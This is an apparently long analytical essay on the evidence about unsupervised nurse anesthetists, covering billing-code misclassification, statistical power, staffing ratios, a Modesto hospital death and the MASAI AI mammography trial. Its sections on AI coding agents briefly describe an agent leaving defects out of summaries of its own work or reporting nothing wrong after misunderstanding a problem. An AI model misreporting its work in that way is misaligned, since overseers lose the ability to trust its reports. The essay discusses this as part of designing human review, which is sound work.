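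A whistleblower, Nicolle O'Neill, challenged this practice in a fraud suit against the anesthesia company Somnia and others. She argued that a provider who bills QZ is telling the government that no anesthesiologist supervised the case. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed her claims about the code in *United States of America et al v. Somina, Inc., et al* (2018), holding that "unless the service was medically directed, the QZ code may be employed". Coronis Health, a billing company, reports that nearly all of Medicare's contractors now accept QZ for incomplete medical direction.

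A practice that employs both professions has good reason to use QZ. Under medical direction, Medicare pays half the fee to the anesthesiologist and half to the nurse anesthetist. Under QZ, the nurse anesthetist gets the full fee, so the practice collects the same total without having to document the seven duties. MAANA's *Billing chart 0424* (2024), a guide from nurse anesthetists in Massachusetts, notes that the two professions can still work as a care team under QZ. ASA objects to studies that use QZ to identify nurse anesthetists working alone, so the two professions largely agree on what the code means.

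It is harder to say how often an anesthesiologist takes part in a QZ case. According to *Anesthesiologists Are Affiliated with Many Hospitals Only Reporting Anesthesia Claims*, 538 hospitals used QZ on every anesthesia claim in a 5 percent sample of Medicare patients in 2013. Of these hospitals, 47.5 percent had affiliated anesthesiologists, and they handled 60.4 percent of the cases. Few would be expected to have one if QZ reliably meant that no anesthesiologist was involved. An affiliation doesn't show who was in the operating room, since the anesthesiologist may have come in one day a week or treated only patients with chronic pain. The share of QZ cases involving an anesthesiologist could therefore be far below 60 percent, but it is very unlikely to be close to zero.

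QZ isn't a reliable sign of an opt-out either. *Practice model trends in Medicare payments across states and regions* labels all QZ cases "undirected" and reports that they made up more than 85 percent of Medicare anesthesia payments in Arkansas in 2019, three years before the state opted out. Nationally, their share rose from 20.8 percent in 2010 to 28.6 percent in 2019. Some of that rise may reflect a change in how practices bill, with the same people still in the operating room.

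Sorting cases by billing code can also miss a nurse anesthetist's involvement. When a case requires the full services of both an anesthesiologist and a nurse anesthetist, CMS lets the anesthesiologist bill with AA and the nurse anesthetist with QZ. Neither code indicates medical direction, so Dulisse and Cromwell's sorting rules would have put the case under "anesthesiologist alone". If an anesthesiologist joined a nurse anesthetist's case because the patient was in trouble, and the patient died, the study could have counted the death under anesthesiologists working alone. Such cases are presumably rare, but deaths are also rare, so a few misclassified deaths could affect the comparison.

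### How mislabeling shrinks a difference

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of every 1,000 patients die when an anesthesiologist is involved and 30 die when none is. Suppose also that 40 percent of the cases labeled "nurse anesthetist alone" actually had an anesthesiologist. The death rate in that group would be 60 percent of 30 plus 40 percent of 25, or 28 per 1,000. Researchers would see a difference of 3 deaths per 1,000 instead of 5, and they would need nearly three times as many patients to detect it. With 60 percent mislabeled, the difference would fall to 2, and they would need about six times as many.

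If both groups contain mislabeled cases, the measured difference between them shrinks by the sum of the two mislabeled shares. With 40 percent mislabeled in one group and 20 percent in the other, it shrinks by 60 percent, leaving 40 percent of the true difference.

Random mislabeling can hide a difference but can't create one, so it weakens the studies that found no gap more than it weakens Silber's Pennsylvania study, which found one. But the mislabeling may not be random. An anesthesiologist is most likely to miss one of the seven duties on a busy day when another patient is in danger. If the patients in her other rooms do worse on such days, their results are wrongly counted as those of nurse anesthetists working alone, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

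In their Cochrane review, Lewis and colleagues judged that four of the six studies they reviewed had a medium risk of assigning patients to the wrong group, one had a low risk, and one gave too little detail to tell.

Billing codes can also distort before-and-after comparisons. Some patients in the 2010 study's nurse-anesthetist-alone group probably had an anesthesiologist both before and after the opt-out, so their steady results diluted any effect on the others. Billing habits might also have changed. MAANA stresses that QZ is not exclusive to opt-out states, which suggests that some billers think it is. If they switched to QZ only after the governor's letter, care-team cases would have moved into the nurse-anesthetist-alone group with no change in the operating room. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale, because nurse anesthetists' share of cases grew just as fast in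 the other states.

### Gaps in the 2010 study's records

At some hospitals, Medicare pays for nurse anesthetists' work through the hospital's own claim, so the anesthetist doesn't bill separately. Dulisse and Cromwell assigned surgical stays at these "pass-through" hospitals to nurse anesthetists working alone. This was a reasonable guess about who gave the anesthesia, but it assumed that an anesthetist was present for every procedure. At other hospitals, the researchers could use a missing bill to identify and remove patients whose procedure hadn't needed an anesthetist. They couldn't do this at pass-through hospitals, so the nurse anesthetist group may include people who had a pacemaker lead placed with no anesthetist present. The paper doesn't report how many stays came from these hospitals.

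The researchers left out ambulatory surgery centers, so the study provides no evidence about outpatient surgery. Memtsoudis and colleagues later reported worse outpatient results for nurse anesthetists working alone.

The study also excluded anyone with two hospital stays in the same quarter, so exclusion depended partly on arbitrary calendar cutoffs. A patient who had surgery in early January and returned in February was excluded, while one who had surgery in late March and returned in April was not. Because the study counted only deaths in the hospital, a patient who died at home a week after discharge counted as a survivor. These gaps bias the comparison only if they affected the groups or periods differently. Otherwise they mainly reduce the number of bad outcomes the study could detect.

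Merging seven patient safety indicators into a single yes-or-no outcome also made the study less sensitive. Suppose that complications of anesthesia affect 1 patient in 1,000 and that the other six indicators together affect 19. If complications of anesthesia doubled, the combined figure would rise only from 20 to 21 per 1,000, a 5 percent increase. Two of the seven indicators are kinds of death, so the complication result isn't a fully independent check on the mortality result.

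### How much the safety indicators miss

AHRQ's researchers designed the indicators for screening, to flag cases that someone should then review. They had few validation studies to rely on, so they asked panels of clinicians whether the 34 most promising candidates seemed sensible, according to *Measures of Patient Safety Based on Hospital Administrative Data*. They recommended 20 of the 34 for use in hospitals. Dulisse and Cromwell, like others who had only claims data, used the indicators to measure complications without checking any patient's chart.

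Later checks of the indicators were discouraging. *Quantity Over Quality*, a review of hospital quality measures, describes a 2008 study by Isaac and Jha in which several indicators had little or no relationship, or an inverse one, with other measures of hospital quality, and correlated poorly with deaths in the hospital. Another study found that 12 of the indicators were moderately good at identifying real safety problems but needed revision before anyone based payments on them. Glance, Li and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Impact of date stamping on patient safety measurement in patients undergoing CABG* that it was still unknown whether the indicators could distinguish complications from illnesses that patients already had. AHRQ (2025) received another set of recommended changes to the indicators in December 2025.

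Researchers can test such codes by having clinicians read the patients' charts. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* lists many of these tests, and their results vary widely. Among patients who had surgery for head and neck cancer, the charts contained 544 complications and the administrative data only 195. The administrative data were accurate for major complications but missed many minor ones. In a study of strokes, the administrative data overstated the number, recording 131 when the charts confirmed only 34.

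A Korean study, *Accuracy assessment of patient safety incident (PSI) codes and present-on-admission (POA) indicators*, had the worst results. Of 1,032 confirmed cases of harm to patients, only 90 (8.7 percent) had a safety code marked as a problem that began in the hospital. For harm from surgery and other procedures, the figure was 13.6 percent. Such codes also appeared in 4.4 percent of cases in which no harm had occurred.

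With error rates like these, a large change in safety would barely show in the codes. If the share of patients actually harmed rose from 5 percent to 7.5 percent, the share with a safety code would rise only from about 4.6 percent to 4.7 percent, because most of the codes in both periods are false alarms. American coding is probably better than this, and the Korean codes differ from AHRQ's. But none of these checks covered anesthesia complications specifically, and nobody seems to have measured how many of those complications Medicare claims captured between 1999 and 2005.

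ASA adds that small hospitals may record fewer complications because they have fewer resources for coding. Nurse anesthetists often staff those hospitals, so the missing records would make their care look safer than it is. This is a good objection to comparisons between hospitals, such as Needleman and Minnick's study of childbirth. A before-and-after comparison is less vulnerable, because a hospital that always records a third of its complications still shows the correct percentage change. Lewis and colleagues trusted the records of deaths but judged every study that reported complications to have a high or unclear risk of bias on that outcome.

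### How many extra deaths the 2010 study could have missed

The records of deaths are better, so the number of patients becomes the main limit. Judging by their share of cases, nurse anesthetists working alone handled about 8,000 of Dulisse and Cromwell's stays before the opt-outs and 6,000 after. About 2.2 percent of these patients died. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is then

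√(0.022 × 0.978 × (1/8,000 + 1/6,000)) ≈ 0.0025,

or 2.5 deaths per 1,000 patients. A confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the change in the death rate is uncertain by about 5 per 1,000 in either direction (0.5 percentage points). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise, the rise has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7 per 1,000. Deaths would have had to increase by about a third, from 22 per 1,000 to 29.

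If the opt-outs had caused Silber's 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 among all patients of nurse anesthetists working alone, the study would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the increase. If surgeons had stopped supervising in only half of these cases, the study could have reliably detected the harm only if there were at least 14 extra deaths per 1,000 among the patients who lost supervision.

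The paper gives no interval for the 6 percent rise in the odds of death among patients of nurse anesthetists working alone, but the same arithmetic puts it at roughly 16 percent lower to 33 percent higher. The study is therefore good evidence against a doubling of deaths among these patients, but weak evidence about whether deaths rose by 10 or 20 percent.

These rough estimates treat the 14,000 patients as independent, ignoring clustering by state. The patients came from only fourteen states, and those in the same state share hospitals, surgeons and referral habits. If one large hospital in Minnesota hired a better surgical team in 2003, hundreds of patients' chances improved together. The real interval is therefore wider than the calculated one.

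Among patients of anesthesiologists working alone, the adjusted death rate fell from 3.82 to 1.32 percent in one year, which shows how unstable such results can be. With about 4,500 patients a year, chance should move this rate by only a few deaths per 1,000, so a fall of 25 per 1,000 is far too large for chance alone to explain.

A likely cause is the reweighting of the anesthesiologists' cases to match the nurse anesthetists' mix of diagnosis groups. If anesthesiologists treated two patients in a group where nurse anesthetists treated fifty, and one of the two died, that death could count as twenty-five. A few such deaths could move the whole rate, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of patients.

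### Deaths caused by anesthesia

Most patients who die after surgery die of something else, so it might seem better to count only the deaths that anesthesia caused. US death certificates for 1999–2005 put deaths related to anesthesia at about 8 per million surgical hospital stays. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from one rate, p₁, to another, p₂, a study needs about

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

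patients in each group. For a doubling from 8.2 to 16.4 per million, that is about 2.9 million patients per group. The fourteen early opt-out states would take more than fourteen years to supply one such group from all of their Medicare surgery.

Even a study of that size would depend on correctly classifying a few dozen deaths, about 24 in one group and 48 in the other. Deciding which deaths to count is difficult. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *What is the Incidence and Common Cause of Anesthetic Death in 2014?* gives the example of a patient who dies of a heart attack the day after surgery. The anesthesiologist managed the patient's blood pressure, the surgeon put stress on the heart, and a nurse may have forgotten a heart drug. The patient's own illness may have been the main cause.

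The number of deaths attributed to anesthesia depends heavily on how researchers handle uncertain cases. In *Perianesthetic and Anesthesia-Related Mortality in a Southeastern United States Population* (2018), three anesthesiologists reviewed 592 deaths that occurred within 48 hours of an anesthetic, among 785,467 anesthetics given between 2011 and 2016. They attributed only 4 deaths entirely to anesthesia, or about 5 per million anesthetics. In another 18, they couldn't rule out that anesthesia had played a part. Including those 18 raises the rate to 28 per million. Even at that rate, a study would need about 840,000 patients per group to detect a doubling.

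Counting all deaths avoids these judgments, but even a large increase in anesthesia-related deaths can be hard to detect in the total. Anesthesia played or may have played a part in 22 of the 592 deaths, so doubling those 22 would raise the total by less than 4 percent. If the same share applied to the 2010 study, which had 22 deaths per 1,000, a doubling would add about 0.8 per 1,000, and the study could reliably detect only a change of 7 or more. If Silber is right that anesthesia contributes to many more deaths than people recognize, counts of all deaths are more informative than this calculation suggests, but the 2010 study still could not have reliably detected a change of 2 or 3 per 1,000.

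### "No significant difference" and "equally safe"

A result is not statistically significant when its confidence interval includes zero difference, but the interval usually includes many other values too. ASA compares finding a difference to reaching a guilty verdict, since both require strong evidence. The comparison is apt, because a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no difference, just as an acquittal doesn't prove innocence.

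To show that a new arrangement is about as safe as the old one, researchers must choose in advance a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they would accept. They succeed if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. The table applies a margin of 2 extra deaths per 1,000, chosen only for illustration, to two real comparisons and an invented one.

| Comparison | Interval: extra deaths per 1,000 | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
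|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anesthetists alone, after opt-outs compared with before (rough estimate) | −4 to +6 | No | No |
| Care teams with an anesthesiologist assistant compared with a nurse anesthetist (Sun's group) | −3 to +1 | No | Yes |
| Invented example | +0.3 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The two real comparisons both found "no significant difference", but only the one by Sun's group rules out an increase of more than 2 deaths per 1,000. As the invented example shows, a very large study may find that a policy is slightly more dangerous and still support it, if people agreed beforehand that the benefit was worth such a small risk.

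Ruling out a small increase in deaths requires a large sample. If the true death rate had stayed at 22 per 1,000, Dulisse and Cromwell would have needed about 340,000 patients of nurse anesthetists working alone in each period to show that it had risen by less than 1 per 1,000, but they had fewer than 10,000.

Even careful writers shift between saying that studies didn't find a difference and saying that there was none. Lewis and colleagues wrote in their abstract that two studies "failed to find a difference" in deaths among women having caesarean sections. In the summary for general readers, they wrote that most studies "stated that there was no difference" in how many people died. A legislator who reads only the summary could reasonably think that researchers had shown the two professions to be equally safe.

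*Practice model trends in Medicare payments across states and regions* describes studies of quality as having "repeatedly shown no significant differences" between anesthesia arrangements. Several of those studies relied on the same billing codes, and in each of them sicker patients tended to go to anesthesiologists. Combining the studies would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the errors they share. Repetition would help more if the studies were independent and had different weaknesses.

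### What to record about an AI system's work

A software company that wants to know whether its coding agent still needs human sign-off can avoid some of these problems because it designs its own logs. It should be wary of using records it keeps for another purpose. If an auditor requires an approval on every change, engineers will approve changes they haven't read. They may also informally read and fix a change that the log lists as unreviewed. These errors shrink the measured benefit of review, just as QZ can shrink the difference between anesthetists. The company should decide what counts as a review before it looks at any results. The log should then show who opened the change, what they read and altered, and whether another person or AI system also checked it.

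Measuring harm is harder, because people who report on their own work may misreport it. Sun, Dutton and Jena (2018), in *Comparison of Anesthesia Times and Billing Patterns by Anesthesia Practitioners*, examined the anesthesia times that 4,221 practitioners reported. Medicare pays for this time in 15-minute units. For 212 of them, an unusually large number of the reported times were multiples of five minutes, and these practitioners billed an average of 21.5 minutes more per case than expected. Similarly, a team that built an AI agent has a reason to classify a failure as the customer's mistake, and an agent that summarizes its own work may leave out a defect it never noticed.

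Removing the reviewer can also make the record look better. Engineers who review changes log the defects they find, so when they stop reviewing, fewer defects enter the log even if the agent makes just as many. The company could ask people outside the team to examine a random sample of changes, without telling them which ones an engineer had already reviewed. These examiners would need to spend equal effort on reviewed and unreviewed changes and look at the versions the company released, so that defects an engineer had already fixed don't count against the reviewed group.

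## What the supervisor adds: staffing ratios, lapses and a hospital inspection

A Medicare bill shows little of what a supervisor did during a case. A good supervisor can change the plan before surgery, be in the room when the patient goes to sleep, and take over if something goes wrong. Patients seem to do slightly worse when one anesthesiologist covers several operating rooms. In 2024, state inspectors in Modesto, California, described a death at a hospital where surgeons and anesthesiologists each said supervising the nurse anesthetists was not their job.

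### Preventing complications and surviving them

The failure-to-rescue rate, the share of patients with a serious complication who die, is the closest measure of rescue. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 surgical patients have a serious complication at each of two hospitals. If 8 of those 100 die at one hospital and 12 at the other, the failure-to-rescue rates are 8 and 12 percent, even though the complication rates are the same. In Pennsylvania, Silber's group found a difference in failure-to-rescue rates but not in complication rates.

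The rate depends heavily on record-keeping. If the better hospital recorded only 50 of its 100 complications, including the 8 fatal ones, its rate would appear to be 16 percent, worse than that of the hospital where more patients died. Surgeons, ward nurses and intensive care staff also do much of the rescuing, often days after the anesthetist has left, so a high rate may have nothing to do with the anesthesia.

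### One anesthesiologist, several operations

In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), Burns, Kheterpal and their coauthors tested whether patients' rates of complications and death varied with how many operations their anesthesiologist covered at once. They studied electronic records of major inpatient surgery, excluding heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals from 2010 to 2017. They used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of overlapping operations each patient's anesthesiologist covered during the case. They then matched patients on health, operation and hospital characteristics, which left 578,815 patients.

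The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication, such as bleeding, infection or heart trouble. After adjustment, it affected 5.06 percent of patients when the anesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations, 5.25 percent at two to three, and 5.75 percent at three to four. Compared with the one-to-two group, the odds ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.08) for the two-to-three group and 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) for the three-to-four group. The three-to-four group also did worse than the two-to-three group, with an odds ratio of 1.10, according to 2 Minute Medicine. These figures combine complications and deaths, so they don't show that deaths rose by 14 or 15 percent.

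The figures also reveal little about rescue. A patient with one of the listed complications counts once, whether or not they survive, so slower rescue would barely change the total. If thin supervision caused the extra 6.9 cases per 1,000, it did so mostly by letting more complications happen. In the Pennsylvania study, complications were equally common, but survival after them differed. Both studies associate more of an anesthesiologist's attention with better results, but their findings differ on how it helps. That is a reason to doubt that either study has isolated the effect of supervision.

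Hospitals probably give an anesthesiologist fewer rooms when the patients are very sick, which would make thin supervision look safer than it is. But anesthesiologists also cover more rooms when a hospital is short of staff, and the surgeons and ward nurses may be overstretched on those days too, which could make thin supervision look more dangerous than it is. For an unrecorded condition that tripled the risk to explain the whole gap between the one-to-two and three-to-four groups, it would have to affect 10 percent of patients in the one-to-two group and 18 percent in the three-to-four group. A smaller imbalance would explain the Pennsylvania result. The 4 percent increase at two to three operations is much easier to explain this way, since 10 and 12 percent would be enough.

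In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, Kheterpal said that more research was needed to replicate the findings, but that fixing whatever caused them could spare "hundreds of thousands of patients" an adverse event. Preventing that many would take a very long time, because even if staffing caused the whole difference, bringing every patient in the sample down to the one-to-two rate would have prevented about 1.5 events per 1,000 operations. At that rate, preventing 200,000 events would take about 130 million operations.

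Every patient in the study had an anesthesiologist, so the results can't be extended to care without one. Partial supervision could in principle be worse than full supervision or none, because a nurse anesthetist who expects help may go ahead with a hard case and then find the anesthesiologist busy, while one who knows that no one is coming may refuse the case or send the patient elsewhere.

A newer study looked at anesthesiologists' fatigue rather than their workload. ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) reports that when a case began after the anesthesiologist had worked for at least 16 hours without a break, the main combined outcome was no worse, but more patients died in the hospital. Slower rescue could produce this pattern, but so could chance or the urgent cases that can't wait until morning.

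### When two patients need the same person

An anesthesiologist who medically directs several cases at once must take part in the most demanding steps of each. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) checked how often that is possible. They took a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital and marked the minutes when each patient needed an anesthesiologist. These included times when the patient was going to sleep, waking up or being turned over, or had prolonged danger signs such as blood oxygen below 90 percent for two minutes.

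They then calculated how often lapses would have occurred at different staffing levels. A lapse was a period of at least five minutes when more patients needed an anesthesiologist than there were anesthesiologists, even if all of them covered for one another. The table shows the percentage of days with at least one lapse.

| Period | One anesthesiologist per two rooms | One per three rooms |
|---|---|---|
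| Whole day | 35 | 99 |
| After 8 a.m., ignoring staff breaks | 0 | 14 |
| After 8 a.m., counting cover for staff breaks | 2 | 62 |

The 99 percent figure is the share of days with at least one lapse, not the share of patients affected. The rooms handled about 62 cases a day, so one lapse a day could affect as few as one patient in 62. The true share is probably higher, because a day with ten lapses counts the same as a day with one.

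Adding a third room more than doubles the chance that two patients will need the anesthesiologist at once. If each patient needs her 20 percent of the time, at random moments, two rooms need her at once 4 percent of the time. With three rooms, at least two need her at once about 10 percent of the time, and with four rooms, 18 percent. Conflicts are more likely in real operating rooms because the first cases start together. On nearly every day, demand for anesthesiologists peaked by 8 a.m., when the first patients were going to sleep, and each of those patients needed one for an average of 22 minutes. An anesthesiologist who is free for most of the day can therefore still be unavailable when a patient is going to sleep, which is the riskiest planned moment.

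Abouleish and Stead objected in a letter that in practice a case may wait until the anesthesiologist is free, and that colleagues help one another. Epstein and Dexter had already allowed for colleagues' help and noted that the only result might be a delay. The objection is still fair, because at each calculated lapse someone has to either wait or go ahead, and the study didn't measure which they did. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought that an experienced nurse anesthetist could put a healthy patient to sleep without an anesthesiologist in the room. If they are right, many lapses are harmless, but the supervisor's presence also adds little in those cases.

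### A death at Doctors Medical Center

Doctors Medical Center in Modesto ended its contract with a group of anesthesiologists in 2023 and hired a company that supplied both anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists. According to one account in Carlson (2024), *Turf war intensifies between physicians, nurse anesthetists at Stanislaus County hospitals*, the hospital doubted it could recruit the seven extra anesthesiologists it needed. At least seven of the nurse anesthetists had received their state license within the previous year.

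On April 11, 2024, a patient there died after staff gave her anesthesia for bowel surgery. The California Department of Public Health, which inspects hospitals for Medicare, reconstructed the case from records and interviews. The patient had a blocked bowel, a fast and irregular heartbeat, and a stomach full of fluid that could enter her lungs once she was asleep. Emergency room staff had tried four times to insert a tube to drain the fluid. The admitting doctor had planned heart tests.

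The nurse anesthetist, who had been in the profession for a year, judged the heart tests unnecessary and did not try to drain the stomach. She told inspectors that the patient had refused the stomach tube, but she hadn't recorded this or discussed it with the surgeon or an anesthesiologist. Within minutes of receiving the drugs, the patient vomited 1.5 liters of fluid. The breathing tube went into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. The monitor showed no carbon dioxide, a warning that air may not be reaching the lungs, but the nurse anesthetist blamed fluid in the monitor's line. At 8:11 p.m., about an hour after the patient had entered the operating room, a doctor using a camera found the tube in the esophagus. The team stopped trying to revive the patient at 8:25.

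A supervisor could have helped at every stage, but having an anesthesiologist in the room wasn't enough by itself. The anesthesiologist, who had 25 years' experience, told the inspectors that a patient like this needed heart clearance and a drained stomach first, and that the breathing tube should have gone in while she was awake. But when he came to help during the emergency, he found several nurse anesthetists managing the airway and did not take over. He accepted an assurance that the tube was in the right place, and asked for another check only when the patient had no pulse.

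It was also unclear who was supposed to be supervising. The surgeon was operating on someone else and said he didn't know his patient was already in an operating room. The chief of surgery said that anesthesiologists supervised the nurse anesthetists, but the anesthesiologist who came to help said that anesthesiologists were not responsible for the nurse anesthetists' care. The hospital's rules required "direct supervision", which its medical staff office took to mean that an anesthesiologist would help if asked. But a nurse anesthetist who didn't realize a case was going wrong would have no reason to ask.

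On May 23, 2024, the inspectors declared "immediate jeopardy", which means a hospital's violations have caused or are likely to cause serious harm or death. They found serious actual harm to this patient and serious potential harm to three others. They based the finding on credentialing and scope of practice. In their view, the hospital had let nurse anesthetists diagnose, prescribe and treat without a physician's order, which state law did not allow, and had ignored its own bylaws in approving them. The inspectors lifted the finding on May 29, after the hospital suspended its nurse anesthetists.

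These findings can't show how often unsupervised anesthesia goes wrong. The inspectors based the scope-of-practice finding on five patients, four of whom had needed emergency resuscitation, so the sample wasn't typical. The hospital also had problems unrelated to nurse anesthetists. Inspectors reviewed its approval of 25 staff members, including three surgeons and an anesthesiologist, and found that it had approved none of them properly. Two days before the finding about nurse anesthetists, they had declared a separate immediate jeopardy over infection control. A hospital run this badly might have lost the patient even under different supervision rules.

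### How each side read the inspections

Beck presented the Modesto findings as a warning about what can happen in opt-out states when hospitals neglect state law and physicians' orders. He argued that credentialing and supervision are "core patient safety mechanisms", not mere paperwork. The case supports him on credentialing, but it supports his claim about the danger of opt-outs only if the opt-out led the hospital to work this way, and the staffing contract came 14 years after California's governor sent the opt-out letter.

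CANA (2024), the state's association of nurse anesthetists, accused a single inspector, an anesthesiologist working under contract for the state, of targeting hospitals and spreading misinformation. It pointed out that the state's other inspectors had never raised the issue, which could mean that this inspector was biased or that the others missed something. According to Carlson, three state legislators also complained that the team began by pulling the records of nurse anesthetists' patients. If so, the inspectors had no comparable review of anesthesiologists' patients. The department did not comment on the allegations. Bias could have affected which cases the inspectors chose and how they interpreted the law, but not the fact that the breathing tube was misplaced.

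AANA accused ASA of "fearmongering" over a report that was still under investigation. But the hospital acknowledged to its staff that it had granted nurse anesthetists privileges for procedures they had not previously performed there, and said it would redo the process, according to Becker's ASC's *Hospital cited for 'immediate jeopardy' for CRNA use in sedations*.

The law was unclear enough that both sides could say it supported them. The health department had told hospitals in *Procedural Sedation Policies and Procedures* (2015) that California's nurse anesthetists "do not require physician supervision". The 2024 finding relied on the lack of a physician's order, which is a separate requirement, though the difference might be small for a nurse anesthetist in practice. In September 2024, the department wrote to hospitals again to explain that nurse anesthetists may not practice medicine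 but may perform certain medical functions under procedures developed with physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California clarifies CRNAs' role amid scope of practice debate*. The law firm Fennemore, in *California Department of Public Health (CDPH) 'All Facilities Letter' and Survey Activities*, read the same letter as reaffirming nurse anesthetists' independence.

Suspending the nurse anesthetists also led hospitals to cancel, delay or transfer nearly 1,000 procedures, by CANA's count, 80 percent of them for patients on Medicare or Medi-Cal, the state's program for people with low incomes. Nobody seems to have followed those patients to see whether the delays hurt them. An inspector can report a death after unsupervised anesthesia, but it is much harder to link a patient's decline on a waiting list to the suspensions.

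Inspectors had already cited a second Modesto hospital, Stanislaus Surgical Hospital, in January 2024. They concluded, Carlson reported, that a lack of supervision by anesthesiologists had led to "possible avoidable situations" in which ten patients did badly and needed a transfer to a hospital with more advanced care. We can't tell whether ten is a lot without knowing how many patients the nurse anesthetists treated and how often anesthesiologists' patients needed a transfer. Medicare ended its agreement with Stanislaus that September because the hospital did not meet the program's conditions, according to CMS's *Legal Notice of Termination from Medicare Program* (2024).

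Carlson reports that the inspection team at Doctors Medical Center recommended having one anesthesiologist oversee four nurse anesthetists. This would at least have made someone responsible for reviewing the plan for a patient with a full stomach and an irregular heartbeat. But it is also the lowest level of staffing that Burns's group studied, and lower than the level at which Epstein and Dexter predicted a lapse almost every day. If the other three patients had been going to sleep at the same moment, the anesthesiologist might still have been with one of them.

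### Reviewers with too much to read

A software company considering dropping human sign-off should first find out how many defects its reviewers catch. It can plant known defects in some of the coding agent's changes, record how many the engineers find, and remove the rest before release. It can also assign reviewers' workloads at random, which hospitals did not do in the staffing study, so that it doesn't mistake the effects of other problems on busy days for the effect of workload.

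Suppose the agent introduces 50 serious defects per 1,000 changes. Engineers who review 10 changes a day catch 30 of them, and engineers who review 40 a day catch 10. Moving everyone from 10 to 40 a day lets through 20 more defects per 1,000 changes, and ending review after that lets through only 10 more. A manager who looks only at the second step may conclude that review was never worth much. The company should treat the increase in workload as a partial removal of review and evaluate it as carefully as it would evaluate ending review.

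Engineers can also be overloaded at some hours even if their average workload is manageable. If agents run overnight and 30 changes are waiting at 9 a.m., the engineers may rush through the riskiest ones and have little to do by the afternoon. The company could stagger the work, as Epstein and Dexter suggested for operating rooms, or hold the dangerous changes until the engineers have time for them.

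Approving changes beforehand is also different from rescuing a system after a bad change. A company that ends approval can still keep an engineer on call to undo mistakes, but that engineer shouldn't depend on the agent to ask for help, because an agent that has misunderstood the problem may report that nothing is wrong. An automatic alarm is better, but people can still explain away a warning, as the staff in Modesto did when the monitor showed no carbon dioxide. The engineer therefore needs the authority to reverse a change as soon as the alarm goes off, without first showing that the agent was wrong.

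## Trials and pilots that removed a human check on AI

Nobody ran a randomized trial before governors began lifting the supervision rule for nurse anesthetists. Swedish researchers did run one on AI in breast screening, in which one radiologist read the mammograms of most women in the AI group, instead of the usual two. The rate of missed cancers stayed within a limit the researchers had set in advance. There is less evidence on software that reads retinal photographs without a clinician, and even less on an AI system in Utah that may eventually renew prescriptions before a doctor sees them.

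### How a non-inferiority trial works

In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers assume that two arrangements work equally well and need strong data to conclude otherwise. In a randomized non-inferiority trial, they assume that the new arrangement is worse by at least the non-inferiority margin. The new arrangement passes only if the confidence interval includes no shortfall that large.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the check. The two sides in anesthesia have argued since 2001 about who should bear that burden. It also removes the advantage of running a small study, because a small study's wide confidence interval will probably extend past the margin. A carelessly run trial can still make the new arrangement more likely to pass. For example, if half the staff assigned to work without a check ask a colleague to look anyway, the two groups become more alike.

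A noninferiority trial's margin deserves as much scrutiny as its result. Dulisse and Cromwell's nurse anesthetist patients died at a rate of 22 per 1,000. At that rate, a relative margin of 20 percent would allow up to 4.4 extra deaths per 1,000, nearly twice the harm that Silber's group reported in Pennsylvania.

No trial of this kind seems to exist for unsupervised nurse anesthetists. CMS said in 2001 that it planned no experiment, and the Cochrane reviewers doubted that patients or ethics committees would accept one. If supervision made no difference, a trial would need about 54,000 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out Silber's 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000. That is a large trial, but the Swedish researchers recruited almost exactly that many women per group.

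Someone would have to announce how many extra deaths are acceptable and then ask patients to enroll, which is probably the harder part. The Swedish researchers could make their case more easily because a radiologist would still read every mammogram in their trial.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The trial is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Sweden invites most women to screening every one and a half to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In standard screening, two breast radiologists read each mammogram, and they are scarce, as Lund University notes.

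Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The trial therefore removed the second radiologist for lower-risk mammograms, but it did not test AI reading alone, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

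The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Result | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
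| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers that were large or had spread locally (T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

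The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The margin was 20 percent, so the upper end of the interval had to stay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. By the usual approximation, two more cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed.

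If the two kinds of screening had been exactly equal, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. It passed because the AI group did somewhat better. The absolute numbers are more reassuring, since even the upper end of the interval means only about 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

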